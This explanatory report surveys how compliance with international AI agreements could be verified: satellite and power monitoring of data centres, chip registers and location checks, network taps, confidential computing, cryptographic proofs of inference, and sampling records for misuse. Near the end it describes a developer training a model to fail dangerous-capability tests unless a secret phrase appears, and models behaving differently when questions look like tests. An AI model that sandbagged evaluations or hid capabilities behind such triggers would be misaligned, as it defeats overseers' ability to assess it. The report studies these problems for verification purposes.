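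Later researchers kept most of these methods but changed the emphasis. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that they concentrate more on controlling what known chips do than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as violations come to need less computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, regard satellite images as a supplement and rely more on staff, intelligence agencies and devices attached to the chips.

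### Buildings, heat and electricity

Analysts recognise AI data centres from above mainly by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and nearby electrical substations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research institute then estimates a site's size by counting the cooling units, measuring their fans and calculating how much heat the equipment can remove. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so analysts can estimate the site's power from its cooling capacity, and then roughly how many chips it holds. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

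Epoch AI expects its estimate of how much power a site's computers can draw to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. It has also made large errors, such as calculating an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin after its analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another. Some Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling fans outside.

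Satellites have plenty of time to spot a new site. Large AI data centres take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), and even free, low-resolution images show the land clearing. Once the building is finished, thermal images can help show whether it is running. Epoch AI gets some of its thermal images from drones, though, and a rival government can keep drones out of its airspace.

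Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for recognising a site at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. A site of that size may stand out because it has a row of cooling towers beside a fairly small building. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container, and many forms of covert misuse would need no more than a hundred.

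The 10 MW limit comes from one test, in which an image-recognition program found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The program only had to recognise data centres in a sample of images, but a search of a whole country would also turn up many buildings that resemble them. Intelligence agencies may do better than the program, but a state may hide its site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding the larger number would be difficult.

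Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of its sites are in the United States, where companies and local governments publish many details. Outsiders can also learn something about Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the computing capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Two governments would need a method that both could repeat, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse satellite images.

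Electricity records can reveal an AI data centre in an ordinary-looking building, because AI chips often draw heavy, steady power day and night. But so do aluminium smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm about AI training. The verifier would need the utility's help, or a spy, to get the records, and a site with its own power station might not appear in them.

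### Following the chips

Chips are easier to trace than data centres because few companies can make them. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in its estimates to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A state that had collected all of those would have enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips.

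The AI Futures Project, a research group, is more optimistic. Its essay *Introducing Plan A*, which proposes a deal between the United States and China, estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If that share applied to the 20.2 million, about 300,000 chips would still be missing. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" in the group's modelling of covert projects.

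A verifier cannot tell where a chip is from its owner's name, or who is using it from its location. Tencent, a Chinese company, made a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 to use 15,000 advanced Nvidia chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes such rentals as neither clandestine nor illicit under American law at the time. A verifier who found all those chips in Japan would still have to ask the provider what Tencent was doing with them.

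Customs and financial records can fill some of the gaps. Large purchases may stand out. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a data centre costs about $30 billion per gigawatt, or $450 million for a 15 MW site. A company would struggle to hide spending on that scale from its bank, but a government could hide it in a defence budget.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
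| Satellite images | Construction, cooling, rough size | Small or hidden sites, and what the chips do | Days for a new image; a year or more of construction to watch |
| Thermal images | Whether a site is giving off heat | Heat that the operator disguises; the purpose of the work | Days, once an aircraft or satellite is available |
| Electricity records | Heavy, steady power use | Sites with their own power; the kind of work | Hours to months, depending on the utility |
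| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Later resale, rental and secret production | Weeks to months |
| Customs data | Declared movements across borders | Home-made, mislabelled and smuggled chips | Usually monthly |
| Financial records | Large or unusual purchases | State budgets and hidden buyers | Months or years |
| Spies and intercepted messages | Plans and purpose, as well as places | Whatever the agency never hears about | Unpredictable |
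| Reports from staff | Plans and purpose, as well as places | Projects whose staff stay silent | Unpredictable |

Intelligence agencies can find the most revealing evidence, but often can't share it. A government that publishes an intercepted message shows the other side that its communications are insecure, but if the message stays secret, other countries have to trust the government's account of it. A lead may therefore be most useful as a reason to request an inspection, whose results everyone can discuss.

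### Counting and locating chips

A chip register would record each chip's serial number at the factory and every later change of owner or location. Inspectors could then compare the register with the chips they find in a data centre. They would have to enter the building, but would not have to see what the chips were computing or check every chip. If an operator has declared 100,000 chips and secretly removed 1,000, inspectors who check 300 positions at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing.

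Inspectors have done similar work. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each make 18 visits a year to count and check nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency puts numbered, tamper-evident seals on nuclear material. Ansari judges that physical inspection is usable now and that a chip register would need some engineering but no new research. The main obstacle is legal, because no agreement between rival powers requires a register or gives foreign inspectors the right to count AI chips.

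A chip could also prove its approximate location from a distance. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip replies with a signature that only its secret key can produce. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Tokyo receives the reply within four thousandths of a second of sending the number, the chip must be within 600 kilometres. Replies to servers in other places narrow the area further. A cheat can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

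Ansari cites an estimate that the network's several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. But an attacker who extracts a chip's key can answer the servers from another machine. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work warns that current chips can't withstand a well-resourced attacker. Ansari thinks simple software checks could be ready soon, while chips that resist tampering need more research.

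Location checks for chips are starting to appear in products and proposed laws. The Chip Security Act, which American lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would require them on advanced chips before export. That December, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location, partly from signal delay. An optional check helps a company find its own missing chips, but a smuggler won't install it. A compulsory American check would not cover chips that Chinese companies design and make in China, and the Chinese government already suspects that American chips contain hidden controls.

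Registers and location checks work best for chips not yet made. Millions of chips are already in use, and many have changed hands without any common record. Owners would have to declare these chips, and engineers might have to fit them with new devices. If a chip disappears and nobody connects it to the network, a location check can show the verifier that it is missing but not where it is.

Smuggling has already made the records unreliable. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. These chips probably went to many buyers. If a government collected enough of them in one secret project, even an accurate count at every declared data centre would not reveal the project.

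The problem should shrink over time if new chips are registered from the start, because old chips wear out and newer ones are more powerful. This would take years, however, and an agreement signed soon would start with the existing stock of chips.

### How much warning would a verifier get?

Nuclear specialists use "breakout time" to mean how long a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb. In an AI agreement, it is how long a state would need to gain a meaningful advantage after it starts violating the agreement.

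Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and a state secretly starts one with 10,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but achieves only 40 per cent of that in practice. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second and reach the threshold in about 289 days. With 100,000 chips, the state needs about 29 days. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and other equipment, the slower run draws 15 megawatts and the faster one 150 megawatts, though both use about 104 gigawatt-hours in total.

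A state that wants to cheat quickly therefore has to build a larger site, which is easier to see. The 15 MW site is only a little above the size at which satellite recognition starts to fail, and it draws about a thousandth as much power as the computers at the 96 sites in Epoch AI's *Data centers* combined. A 150 MW site would be hard to explain as anything but a large industrial plant.

But the faster run leaves less time to respond. If the verifier needs 60 days to notice a run and confirm what it is, it would still have more than seven months to act against the slow run, but the fast run would have finished a month earlier. The verifier would have to find the large site while the state was building it, when satellites are most useful.

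This reasoning also assumes that the state builds a secret site. It might instead use a declared data centre that already has 100,000 chips. Satellite images would show the same building and cooling equipment, and the power company might notice no change. Breakout would take 29 days and no construction would give warning, so the verifier would depend on monitoring inside the facility.

Better technology also weakens the link between speed and visibility. The newer chips in the table below are hypothetical. Each does four times as much work as an old one and uses twice as much power.

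| Secret project | Chips | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cluster | 10,000 | 289 days | 15 MW |
| Large cluster | 100,000 | 29 days | 150 MW |
| Small cluster split among ten sites | 1,000 at each | 289 days or more | 1.5 MW at each |
| Newer chips | 25,000 | 29 days | 75 MW |
| Newer chips, and an algorithm that needs a tenth of the operations | 2,500 | 29 days | 7.5 MW |

In the last row, the state trains an equally capable model as fast as the large cluster could, at a site too small for satellites to recognise reliably. The run takes only 10²⁵ operations, so it does not break the rule as written. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing a language model needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold reduction would take a little over two years. Negotiators could lower the threshold to keep up, but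 the verifier would then have to monitor many more sites.

Distributed training, which splits a run among distant sites, is slower because the chips must keep exchanging results. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training a 10-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold in the example. Still, Scher and Thiergart think that sites with about 5,000 chips each could one day carry out a large run together. A verifier would then have no single large building to look for, but might notice the heavy data traffic between the sites.

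These changes favour tracking chips over searching for buildings. Dividing a cluster among ten sites hides it from a satellite but leaves the same number of chips missing from a register. Better algorithms do reduce that number, and 2,500 missing chips are much easier to overlook than 100,000.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

An employee may know about a secret project long before a satellite could find it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. The earlier example of a weapons programme used an invented 1 in 5,000 chance each year that any one person talks. At that rate, a project that 1,000 people know about for two years has about a 33 per cent chance of leaking, while one that 100 people know about for a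 month has a chance below 0.2 per cent. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a long effort to build a secret site than a 29-day run at an existing one.

Money and legal protection can encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people shared $83 million after revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. Since January 2026, California has protected certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities.

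Those laws protect people who report a company to their own government. A person who reports her own government's secret project to a rival could be prosecuted for espionage in almost any country, including the United States and China. Even an open press and independent courts may not protect her. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave a British newspaper details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison.

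An AI agreement could require each state to let insiders report violations confidentially to an international body, and to forbid retaliation against them. This would probably work better in a country where a dismissed engineer can hire a lawyer, talk to journalists and find another job. Where the state controls the courts and can punish her family, a written guarantee might persuade nobody to come forward. If most reports came from the more open country, its government might conclude that the agreement exposed its own violations while leaving its rival's hidden.

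Routine interviews can offer informants some protection, because if inspectors speak privately to everybody, a government can't easily tell who has talked. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who can question staff and examine equipment would make an unapproved run extremely hard to hide. That is plausible if the inspectors know about the laboratory and its staff feel free to speak. UN inspectors in Iraq had the right to interview scientists alone, but in January 2003 their head, Hans Blix, reported that the people they had approached would not agree to private interviews in Baghdad. The weapons stockpiles that Washington alleged did not exist, and the scientists' refusal was poor evidence of guilt because fear of their own government was reason enough to want an official present.

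Witnesses may also lie. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American leaders used the claim to argue for the 2003 invasion, and in 2011 the defector admitted making it up. A large reward could tempt others to lie, and a hostile government could plant a false witness to provoke an inspection of a sensitive site. The inspecting body could pay only for information it confirms, and check a report against chip records and satellite images before accusing anyone. These checks would take time, and a verifier may not have enough if a breakout takes 29 days.

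## How can a data centre show what its chips were used for?

Satellite images can show that a data centre is running, and inspectors can count its chips, but neither method reveals whether the chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. The operator's records could show this, but they contain trade secrets and customers' private data, and an operator who planned to cheat could rewrite them before handing them over.

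A cryptographic commitment prevents the operator from secretly rewriting its records. The operator puts each record through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, or to recover a file from its hash unless its contents are easy to guess. Once a rival holds the hash, the operator can't change the record unnoticed, even if it keeps the record secret.

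An operator can hash a false record as easily as a true one, so a hash doesn't show that the record was true. The verifier also needs some control over how the data centre makes its records.

### One request from start to finish

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, describes a way to add such controls to chips already in use. It assumes the worst case, in which each side is a hostile government working with all its companies and some of the world's best hackers. Suppose the United States is checking a data centre in China, and a customer there asks a model to translate a contract.

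The request reaches a group of a few hundred chips through an optical fibre. A splitter, which can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, sends a copy of the light to an American network tap. The tap cuts the traffic into pieces and hashes each one. It can't tell which pieces contain the contract. Because it runs no programmable software, a hacker has little to attack.

The hashes then leave the site through Chinese equipment, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back, then sends it on at irregular times. This removes any message the American device might have hidden in the light or the timing. The American device gets a copy of what the Chinese equipment sent, so it can check that nobody altered the hashes. The Chinese side hashes its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap sent nothing but the hashes. Both governments store the hashes. The operator keeps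 the traffic and writes a manifest, which lists what it claims each stretch of traffic was.

Later, the Americans pick some of the hashes at random and send their choice through a one-way link into a sealed auditing room inside the data centre. The operator must then supply the traffic that matches those hashes. If any of it is missing or has a different hash, the operator fails the challenge.

Each government has its own small, trusted computer in the auditing room. Both computers reassemble the customer's request, compare it with the manifest and have the declared model translate the contract again. Running the model requires fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to trust fully. Each small computer therefore gives the chips the request but withholds the original translation, because a tampered chip could copy it. The small computer compares the two translations itself and then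 checks, for example, whether the model is on a permitted list.

The two computers release a result only if they agree. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and the two governments have to investigate. When nothing is wrong, the result contains only the hashes that the Americans asked about.

| Step | What the verifier relies on | What the inspected party relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the traffic | Its own tap, and inspections to show that no cable goes around it | Inspectable glass parts, and a tap that can send out only hashes |
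| Sending the hashes | A returned copy that shows nobody altered them | Its own calculation of the same hashes, and its own forwarding equipment |
| Choosing records | Its own random choice, made after it has the hashes | A one-way link, so that no data can leave by the same route |
| Re-running the work | Its own small computer | Its own small computer |
| Releasing the result | A returned copy of what its computer sent | A format agreed in advance, and its own power to block anything else |

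The design avoids any chip that both sides would have to trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any circuits, and that the change is hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

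The parties must then place much of their trust in physical security. Somebody has to watch who enters the data centre and what they touch, check the cables, and listen for radio or sound signals that could carry data past the tap. The draft relies on cameras, sensors and perhaps guards of mixed backgrounds who watch one another.

### How many records does the verifier have to check?

If a fraction f of the records breaks the rules and the verifier picks n at random, the chance of picking at least one of the bad records is

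1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If one record in a thousand breaks the rules, a sample of about 3,000 records has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that does. This sample size is enough whether the data centre has made a million records or a trillion. If the share falls to one in 10,000, the verifier needs a sample of about 30,000.

This method may detect even a small campaign of covert misuse. In the earlier example, a million propaganda texts took about 100 of the 876 million chip-hours that 100,000 chips supply in a year. If the chips spent the rest of the year on texts of the same length, about one text in nine million would be propaganda. The verifier would need to sample about 26 million texts for a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one piece of propaganda. Re-running those samples would take only about 2,600 chip-hours, or less than two minutes on all 100,000 chips.

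The formula assumes that the auditors recognise every breach they sample. If they recognise only one in ten, f/10 replaces f in the formula, and 3,000 samples give a 26 per cent chance of finding a breach instead of 95. The use of a forbidden model is fairly easy to recognise, because re-running the request on the declared model should give a different answer. Judging whether a translated campaign leaflet has an innocent purpose is much harder.

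The records must also be complete. If 2 per cent of the traffic bypasses the tap, a verifier who samples the other 98 per cent may never find anything wrong. Sampling would also miss chips at a site that the state never declared. The draft assumes that the monitored chips connect to the outside only through the tapped link, and that the incoming traffic can explain almost all of the outgoing traffic. It leaves open how realistic this is, because the link also carries file transfers, maintenance commands and other customers' data.

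A group of chips could also do forbidden work while sending little traffic through the link. The chips in a training run exchange most of their data with one another, so the verifier would have to tap the connections between them or draw the boundary around the whole cluster. The draft suggests checking what is in the chips' memory as a further precaution.

Large samples also bring false alarms. If faulty hardware or software causes a mismatch in one honest re-run in a million, 26 million samples will produce about 26 mismatches. An inspected state that cheats could blame a real violation on such a fault. The draft therefore calls for tests to find the usual causes of false alarms before anyone relies on the system. It also calls for an agreed series of steps that reveal progressively more information until the two sides can tell a fault from a violation.

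### Could the chips report on themselves?

A verifier that could trust the chips' own records would not need network taps. Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected area called an enclave. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key from the manufacturer. A remote verifier can check the signature to learn which software the chip is running. That software could log every workload.

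The protection reduces a chip's output only modestly. *FlashProve-Next* (Song 2026) cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 in which output fell by 2.9 per cent when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4 per cent when it handled one. Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method.

However, the verifier has to trust the manufacturer. China would have to rely on keys and software from Nvidia, and the United States on those from Huawei. Researchers have repeatedly broken protections of this kind, often with physical access to the machine, which an inspected state always has. Older chips without suitable features would need replacing, and new ones take years to design and produce.

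Companies have their own reasons to develop the technology. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect model weights and users' data. A company that trusts its chip supplier can adopt it for that purpose, but a rival government may not trust that supplier.

### Running the work again elsewhere

An outside party that has the model and the request can check a reply by running the model again. The operator can make this easier by keeping a fingerprint of the numbers the model calculates while producing the reply. *TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens of a reply. In its developers' tests, the fingerprints exposed every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. Checking the fingerprints was also much faster in these tests than producing the reply.

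Running the same computation twice can still give slightly different results, even if nobody cheats. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can affect the total. On a machine that keeps seven digits, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 1 if the machine subtracts first, but 0 if it adds the 1 first, because rounding removes the 1. AI chips add billions of numbers, and the order may depend on the type of chip or on how many other requests the chip is handling. A tiny difference can change one word of a model's output, which may then change every later word.

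The verifier can allow for small differences, but a cheat may be able to disguise misuse as one of them. Alternatively, engineers can force the additions into a fixed order. Song reports that Verde, a system that does this, slowed a type of high-precision inference on a single chip by 58 to 98 per cent.

Repeating the work elsewhere suits open-weight models, because everyone already has the weights. For a secret model, the inspected state would have to give the outside party a copy of the weights. The auditing room in the retrofit design is meant to avoid this, though it has the same problem with rounding.

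### Proofs that need no second run

Cryptographic proofs could replace both the trusted chip and the second run. The operator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. For each reply, it turns the model's calculation into a very large set of equations and encodes the solution so that one false step would change much of the encoded version. The checker therefore needs to look at only a few randomly chosen parts. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the weights from the checker.

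In November 2026, Anthropic and academic collaborators published FlashProve, an open-source prototype for provable inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development and reveal whether a service has secretly swapped one model for another.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor running 24 threads, or 21 seconds on one thread. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

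Making the proofs takes between 70 and 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same texts with vLLM, a common program for running models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The vLLM figure is for reading a prompt. Writing a reply usually takes longer per token, so the multiple for a whole conversation could be lower.

FlashProve's rate of about 110 tokens a second implies that it could prove 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to do this with the same model. A verifier could also ask for proofs of only some requests, chosen at random. At FlashProve's rate, one H100 could prove 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each in about eight hours.

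The proof covers a simplified version of the model, which uses whole numbers and always picks the most likely next token. Commercial services generally use rounded decimals and some randomness. Ticong reported in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary inference with the simplified model's choices, and none matched at every token. A data centre would therefore have to serve the simplified model or accept a looser check that proves less. FlashProve also handles only 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain. Its main test checked one generated token per request, though the team found no measurable slowdown when it checked every token of a reply.

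*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system with different compromises. It handles up to 16,384 tokens, includes random choices and proves that the model did not stop early. Its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference, but they don't hide the weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model, so the system is suitable only for open-weight models.

Song's FlashProve-Next works with the rounded decimals that real services use, and saves effort by checking only a sample of the calculation. At its default setting, an operator could skip nearly half the calculation in every reply and still pass the check. Cutting this allowance to a tenth would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. With a very small model, proving a reply took roughly 103 times as long as producing it.

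### What else did the chips do?

Even a perfect proof covers only the reply that comes with it. Suppose a data centre proves that its approved model wrote all ten million of yesterday's replies. A thousand of its chips could have been training something else at the same time, and no proof would exist for that work because nobody asked for one. Song adds that such a proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the calculation, but not which chip did the work. The operator could have done the calculation in another building.

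Baker and colleagues therefore split verification into separate tasks. The verifier has to confirm that the declared work was what the operator claimed, and that the models and data involved complied with the rules. It then has to account for how the known chips were used the rest of the time, and look for chips that nobody declared. Proofs and re-computation help mainly with the declared work.

Power meters can help account for the remaining time, because busy chips draw more electricity than idle ones. If a data centre draws 150 megawatts and the verifier can predict the consumption of the declared work to within 5 per cent, up to 7.5 megawatts could be unexplained, enough to run 5,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. Those chips would need about 19 months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the meters would greatly slow a forbidden run, but the same chips could write about 50 million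 propaganda texts an hour.

An operator might also do the declared work more efficiently than it admits. If a job needs 60 chips and the operator declares 100, it can use the other 40 for something else, and the power consumption may still match the declaration. To catch this, the verifier needs a good estimate of how efficiently the job could run. Baker and colleagues list making such estimates as an unsolved research problem.

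### Six layers of evidence

Every method has weaknesses, so Baker and colleagues propose using six, which they call layers. Their July 2025 working paper, based partly on interviews with 18 experts, covers large projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Detailed logs of what each chip did | The verifier may not trust the supplier, and owners may have to replace old chips |
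| Network taps | A record of the data passing between chips, which existing hardware can supply | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | A check that the declared work explains the total activity | Estimates leave room for hidden work |
| Whistleblowers | Knowledge of secret projects and their purpose | Loyal or frightened staff may stay silent |
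| Interviews | A chance to find contradictions between staff accounts | Staff may lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Evidence that the inspected state did not choose to provide | Other countries may be unable to check it |

The researchers think that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. The benefit of combining them depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer has a 50 per cent chance of missing a violation. If the layers fail independently, all six will miss it about 1.6 per cent of the time. If the three technical layers share a flaw that makes them all fail together or not at all, the figure rises to about 6 per cent.

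Taps and sensors could well share a flaw, because both would probably depend on a trusted group of computers to analyse their data. A state that corrupted those computers could defeat both. A secret site would have none of the verifier's equipment, so only staff and spies could reveal it. In the invented example, the three layers that rely on them would all miss the site 12.5 per cent of the time.

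### Testing a model without handing it over

States might agree to release a powerful model only after it had passed a safety test. The developer wouldn't want a rival's testers to copy the weights, and the testers wouldn't want to show the questions to the developer, who could then train the model to answer them. They could put the weights and the questions into a sealed computer that outputs only a score.

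An enclave alone doesn't quite achieve this. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), summarising a report on such "double-blind" tests, explains that an enclave protects one user from the machine's owner, but in these tests two users of the same machine need protection from each other. It compares the problem to a puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They can both read and approve a short program that compares two numbers, and the enclave can prove that it ran only that program. In a safety test, however, the developer's code for running the model and the testers' code for marking the answers may both be secret, so neither side can read the whole program.

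If they solve this, the enclave could publish the score along with a hash of the weights. A data centre could later use re-computation or a cryptographic proof to show that the model it serves has the same hash. The testers would then know they had tested the model being served, without ever holding a copy of it.

A good score may still be a poor guide to how people will use the model. Even slight further training changes the weights, and therefore the hash, so the developer would have to submit the new version for another test. The same weights can also behave differently with new instructions, or with tools such as a web browser. The retrofit design's example rules deal with part of this by requiring developers to commit to the surrounding software as well as the weights.

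A developer could also cheat by training a model to fail a test of dangerous skills unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. If the phrase is ten random letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, so testers would be very unlikely to guess it. A model may also behave differently when the questions look like a test, even if its developer didn't cheat. A matching hash rules out a swapped model, but it can't rule out either problem.

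### How much of this exists?

Several of the parts are already used for other purposes. Stock exchanges and telecommunications companies use network taps, and cloud companies can buy chips with confidential computing. Engineers know how to make a simple device that hashes traffic at full speed, though the system overview reports no known commercial product. The company Amodo Design is studying which kinds of tap would suit AI data centres.

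Nobody has shown the complete retrofit system working between two states that distrust each other. According to the draft, engineers should be able to build most of it from standard parts within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. These figures are targets. The draft does not explain how to install the system securely, and it leaves open where the verifier's own equipment should stand and how the two governments would investigate a mismatch.

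Working prototypes of cryptographic proof systems now exist. FlashProve's code is public, but Ticong notes that Anthropic describes it as an unmaintained research project and has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services. The team proved the protocol's security properties with software that checks mathematical arguments, but this guarantee doesn't automatically extend to the fast program most people would use to check a proof. A start-up called Attestable announced a rival system in August with $20 million of funding. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that Attestable's system handles 16,000 tokens and that the company labels its results "alpha".

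Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. They recommend running pilot projects and paying skilled attackers to look for weaknesses before any government has to rely on the equipment.

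## Can a ban on misusing a permitted model be verified?

A data centre might prove that an approved model wrote every reply it sent, even if some of those replies were propaganda meant to influence a foreign election. The operator would have run a permitted model on declared chips and broken only its promise about what the model would be used for. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the draft design for monitoring data centres with network taps, treats this as the hardest violation to detect. Harack and colleagues also consider model use generally harder to regulate than model development, partly because people run the same model in so many places and for so many reasons.

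### How much computing does misuse take?

Suppose a state wants to hold a million private conversations with another country's voters. Each conversation runs to 5,000 tokens, and the model uses 100 billion weights for each token. By the rule of two operations per weight per token, the campaign takes

10⁶ × 5,000 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 10²¹ operations.

This is a hundred-thousandth of the illustrative training limit of 10²⁶ operations. Chips that answer many separate users usually work less efficiently than chips in a training run. If each chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a quarter of the rate used earlier, a hundred chips would finish the campaign in about 28 hours. A state that started two weeks before polling day would need only ten chips.

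Counting chips can't rule out a campaign this small. If a state owns 100,000 chips and inspectors account for 99.9 per cent of them, the missing 100 are enough to run it. The campaign would use about one in every 315,000 chip-hours that the state's chips supply in a year, whereas a forbidden training run would use nearly 8 per cent of those chip-hours.

The state could also avoid workload checks by downloading an open-weight model and running it on chips that no agreement covers. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for checking inference prove nothing about such chips. They consider a strict rule that would allow only known models on monitored hardware and require states to control where every copy is kept, but they doubt that it is practical when so many people already use open models. The system overview excludes undeclared data centres from its scope. One reader replied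 that the design therefore needs at least a chip-tracking method that both sides trust.

Checks on declared chips would at least force a cheating state to keep a secret supply. But by the earlier rule of thumb of $30 billion per gigawatt, a hidden site for 100 chips would cost about $4.5 million, which would deter few governments.

### Screening records against a list of forbidden uses

On declared chips, auditors could look at what people asked the model to do. The system overview's example list of forbidden uses includes covert influence campaigns, fraud and ransom, and help for unapproved users in fields such as chemical and biological weapons. Software in the sealed auditing room would read a random sample of records and judge whether any matched the list. Simple keyword searches would miss too much, so the draft suggests "inspector agents", AI systems that read a record and return a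 verdict. In one existing protocol, the AI auditor may answer only true, false, unsure or error, which limits how much private information it can reveal.

Because the operator has to keep the records, auditors could screen them again years later with better software. A cheating state would have to guess what future software might recognise.

Harack and colleagues describe a more structured version, in which the operator first declares an "inference plan". The plan might specify the model, the permitted topics, the computing power allowed for each request and the users who may ask sensitive questions. Automated tests would compare the records with the plan. A request from an unlisted user is much easier to define as a breach than a request with a bad motive.

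The sampling rule from the previous section shows which kinds of misuse this could catch. For rare violations it helps to write the rule differently. If auditors read a share s of all records, and V records break the promise, the chance of picking at least one of them is

1 − (1 − s)^V.

The total number of records doesn't affect the chance of detection, so spreading a campaign over several months doesn't help the cheat as long as the auditors keep reading the same share.

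| Records that break the promise | Share the auditors must read for a 95% chance of picking one |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 330,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 100 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 95% |

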